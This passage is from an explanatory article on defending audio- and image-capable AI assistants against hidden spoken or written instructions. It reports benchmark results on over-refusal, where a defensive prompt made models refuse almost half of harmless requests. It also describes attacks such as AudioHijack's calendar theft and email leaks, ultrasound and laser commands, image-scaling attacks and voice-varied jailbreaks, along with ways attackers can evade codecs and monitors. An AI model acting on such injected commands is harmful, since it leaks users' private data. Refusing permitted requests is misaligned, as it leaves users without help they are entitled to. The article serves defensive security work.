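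Finally, the program sends the recording to the model, rejects it or asks for another. Asking a user to repeat a spoken request may help if the interference was brief, as in the requery guard designed against infrasound, but asking for the same altered file again achieves nothing. The assistant could instead summarise the meeting, with no access to email or other tools.

A live conversation leaves less time for these checks. OpenAI's interface normally starts a reply as soon as the user stops speaking, but developers can switch this off and start the reply themselves. They can also retrieve and examine the user's audio after noise reduction and voice-activity detection, when it is much closer to the model's input than the original microphone signal.

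### One picture through the same steps

Image decoders also need a memory limit, because a file of less than 10 megabytes can unpack into 8,000 by 8,000 pixels, which take up 256 megabytes at 4 bytes each. The program should rotate the picture as its metadata specifies, blend any transparency with a fixed background, and then discard the metadata. It should also reject animations unless the task requires them. Anthropic uses only the first frame of an animated GIF, while a person would see every frame.

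If the picture is too large, the program can reject it or shrink it by averaging whole blocks of pixels. Faint text can survive averaging, so the program should also extract any text from the final version and show it clearly to the user or pass it to a detector.

| Step | What it can stop | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding in isolation | Attacks on the decoder | All hidden content |
| Checking format, rate and size | Inconsistent or oversized files | Hidden content in valid files |
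| Filtering before resampling or shrinking | Aliased sound; scaling attacks | Recovered speech; faint text |
| Removing unneeded sound frequencies | Infrasound, if nothing has clipped | Changes within the speech band |
| Re-encoding | Metadata; some calculated patterns | Readable or audible instructions |
| Asking for another input | Brief live interference | A source left running; the same altered file |

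### Compression and its limits

Compression is an attractive general defence because a developer can add it without retraining the model. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) compared ordinary MP3 and Opus compression with three neural codecs, compression programs that learn from examples. They added calculated noise to speech, changing no sample by more than a thousandth of full scale, then measured how many errors two speech recognisers made.

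| Treatment | Word error rate, Whisper | Word error rate, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no compression | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attack, no compression | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attack, MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attack, Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attack, EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Attack, DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Attack, Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

Compressing the attacked audio with MP3 or Opus halved Whisper's errors but caused wav2vec 2.0 to make more errors than it did under the attack alone. Both codecs compressed the audio much more heavily than people normally do for music, to 8 kilobits a second for MP3 and 4.5 for Opus. The neural codecs reduced both recognisers' errors at similar or lower data rates.

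These codecs encode sound in stages. Each stage picks the closest entry in a codebook, subtracts it, and passes the remainder to the next stage. A middle number of stages worked best, because too few damage the speech and too many also preserve the attacker's noise.

This advantage largely disappeared when the attacker accounted for the codec. During the search, Prescott and colleagues replaced each codebook choice with a blend of entries, much as AudioHijack does for discrete audio tokens. The defence had looked stronger than it was under a common but cruder method, which treats the codec as if it passed the sound through unchanged. A developer who tests only with the cruder attack could therefore choose a codec setting that offers little protection.

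Sadasivan and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests on Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model. Compressing the audio with EnCodec stopped almost all of their targeted attacks at several compression levels. Noise reduction was much less reliable. At full strength, it stopped every attack recorded through a microphone, but 70 per cent of the attacks edited into a file still worked. It failed at the other settings. The researchers did not design their attacks to account for EnCodec, and they warn that an informed attacker could.

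### Adding noise and rebuilding the signal

A defender can also bury the attacker's change in random noise and let another program restore the speech. Diffusion models are suited to this because they learn to turn noise back into natural sound or images. A purifier based on one first calculates

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where x is the recording, ε is random noise and a is a number between 0 and 1. If ε has a typical size of 1 and a is 0.9999, the added noise has a typical size of 0.01, ten times the largest change in the codec test. The model then removes the noise in steps. A smaller a hides more of the attack but also more of the speech, so the model has to guess more of what was there.

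*De-AntiFake* (2025), a study of sounds designed to prevent voice cloning, describes filtering, compression and smoothing as easy to use but ineffective. It reports that diffusion-based purification gave the best results in protecting speech-command recognition. Its judgement of compression seems too broad given the EnCodec results, but the attacks in those tests weren't designed to withstand compression. Most purifiers have protected programs that choose from a fixed list, such as commands or speakers. An audio-language model needs much more of the sound preserved, including exact words, music and tone of voice.

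Restoration takes time, which is a problem for a live assistant. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) proposes learning what noise to add so that the system can skip restoration. It describes an earlier purifier that produces better sound but takes longer and needs many attack recordings for training. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) adjusts the strength of purification to each recording because a fixed strength may damage normal recordings or leave strong attacks intact. Both methods protect specialised classifiers, so their results may not carry over to assistants.

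Even a perfect purifier would not stop some of the most serious attacks. An audio purifier is meant to restore natural speech, but a command recovered from ultrasound is already natural speech with some distortion, so removing the distortion could make the command easier to understand. Cleaning a photograph also won't remove a legible sentence hidden in it. Purification is useful against calculated patterns that contain no words, but developers need another defence against hidden spoken or written commands.

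### More refusals, including of harmless requests

A defence can also leave the input unchanged and make the model or a separate guard more likely to treat it as harmful. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects legitimate users. The study tested two defences on ten open models: VoiceShield, a guard program based on Whisper, and a defensive instruction in the prompt. The attacks used audible speech and five methods of getting a harmful request past the model's safety training.

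| Defence | Harmless requests refused | Average attack success | Success of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.5% | 45.8% |
| VoiceShield | 30.7% | 16.5% | 44.1% |
| Defensive prompt | 46.1% | 6.4% | 9.8% |

The strongest attack tried different voices, languages, accents and emotions until one version worked. VoiceShield hardly reduced its success. The defensive prompt was much more effective, but it made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. This benchmark's harmless requests are similar in subject to the harmful ones, so an assistant would probably refuse fewer ordinary questions. Even so, a developer who looked only at the attack rates would choose a prompt that many users would find intolerable.

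*SARSteer* (2025) describes a way to steer a model's internal activations towards refusal while it processes a request. On Kimi-Audio, it reduced the success rate of one spoken attack from 58 to 10 per cent and another from 14 to 6 per cent, with 50 attempts for each. Both attacks searched for persuasive wording or added text before converting the request to speech, but neither searched for ways around SARSteer. The results therefore give little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it.

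Refusing harmful requests may also be the wrong protection against prompt injection. The request "Send this summary to Alex" is harmless when it comes from the user but causes a data leak when it comes from a hidden voice. The words are the same, so the system has to know where they came from.

### Checking who is speaking

Speaker verification compares a voice with a stored profile of the owner. It can stop a stranger's voice from giving commands, whether the voice is audible or arrives by ultrasound or laser. This protection was weaker on the phones tested with lasers because they checked only the wake word. An assistant should check the whole command and compare its voice with that of the wake word.

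But an attacker can imitate the owner's voice, as SUAD does, or replay the owner's own command, as VRIFLE can. Verification programs are also vulnerable to calculated noise, so researchers are developing purifiers for them. A match is therefore only evidence about the recorded voice and doesn't prove that its owner is present and wants the action.

Speaker verification does even less against AudioHijack, because the real user makes the request and only the recording is altered. Instead, the system would have to separate the user's request from the recording and ignore any instructions in the recording. This is easier when the user types the request or uploads the recording as a file. If both arrive through one microphone, software has to work out which sounds came from which source.

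### Limiting what the assistant can do

Developers can also make an assistant wait for approval before it acts. OpenAI's live interface requires approval by default for tools on remote servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to other services. Developers can restrict the list of tools, require approval only for those that change data, or switch approval off. The approval setting doesn't cover functions that run in developers' own programs, so they have to add confirmation for those themselves.

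If the assistant asks "Shall I send it?" and accepts a spoken "yes", an attacker who can send one inaudible command may be able to send the "yes" the same way. An on-screen button is harder to trigger by ultrasound, provided that the assistant can't control the screen itself. The confirmation screen should show the recipient and full content of an email, because a user can't judge a request labeled only "Send message".

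People also become careless when a program asks for approval too often. Least privilege, giving a program only the access it needs for the current task, reduces the number of requests. An assistant summarising a recording from the web rarely needs to read a calendar or send email. If it can do neither, it can't carry out AudioHijack's calendar theft even if the model acts on the sound. This restriction is inconvenient for users who may want the assistant to email the summary.

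Official guidance favours such limits. The 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a non-profit's list of security risks, recommends least privilege and human approval for risky actions. Its entry on prompt injection includes an example of an instruction hidden in an image and calls for more research on defences for multimodal models, but gives no advice about microphones, sampling or audio filters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, suggests designing applications on the assumption that prompt injection can succeed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent it completely. This guidance applies to sound and images as well as text, but it does not cover how to process the signal itself.

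### Where to put the effort

Researchers disagree about which part of the system most needs attention. The best argument for filters is that they can block a whole attack route with little effort, as averaging does for image-scaling attacks and removing HTML comments did in Nakibly and Babo's tests. But each filter blocks only one route, and an attacker can switch to another.

Chen and colleagues conclude from their tests of AudioHijack that reliable detection requires examining the model's internal behaviour, including its attention. Their attention monitor was the strongest defence they tried, although an informed attacker could partly evade it. Training the model to resist attacks could in principle protect every application that uses it, but *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification* notes that such defences are often specific to the attacks used in training. Even those attacks can work,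 as projected images did against the retrained robot-control models.

Trail of Bits recommends user approval for sensitive actions more strongly than safer image resizing. AudioHijack partly supports this, because its email theft worked least often on Voxtral-Mini, the model that tended to ask for confirmation. Confirmation would also work against hidden signals nobody has thought of yet, as long as the user notices that the action is wrong.

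For an assistant that can send money or private data, limiting its actions is the better first step, because a missed signal then does less damage. These limits don't help much when the attack targets the answer itself. For example, a hidden sound could make an assistant leave a decision out of a meeting summary, which takes no special permission or user approval. Preventing that depends on filters, detectors and a model that doesn't follow the sound.
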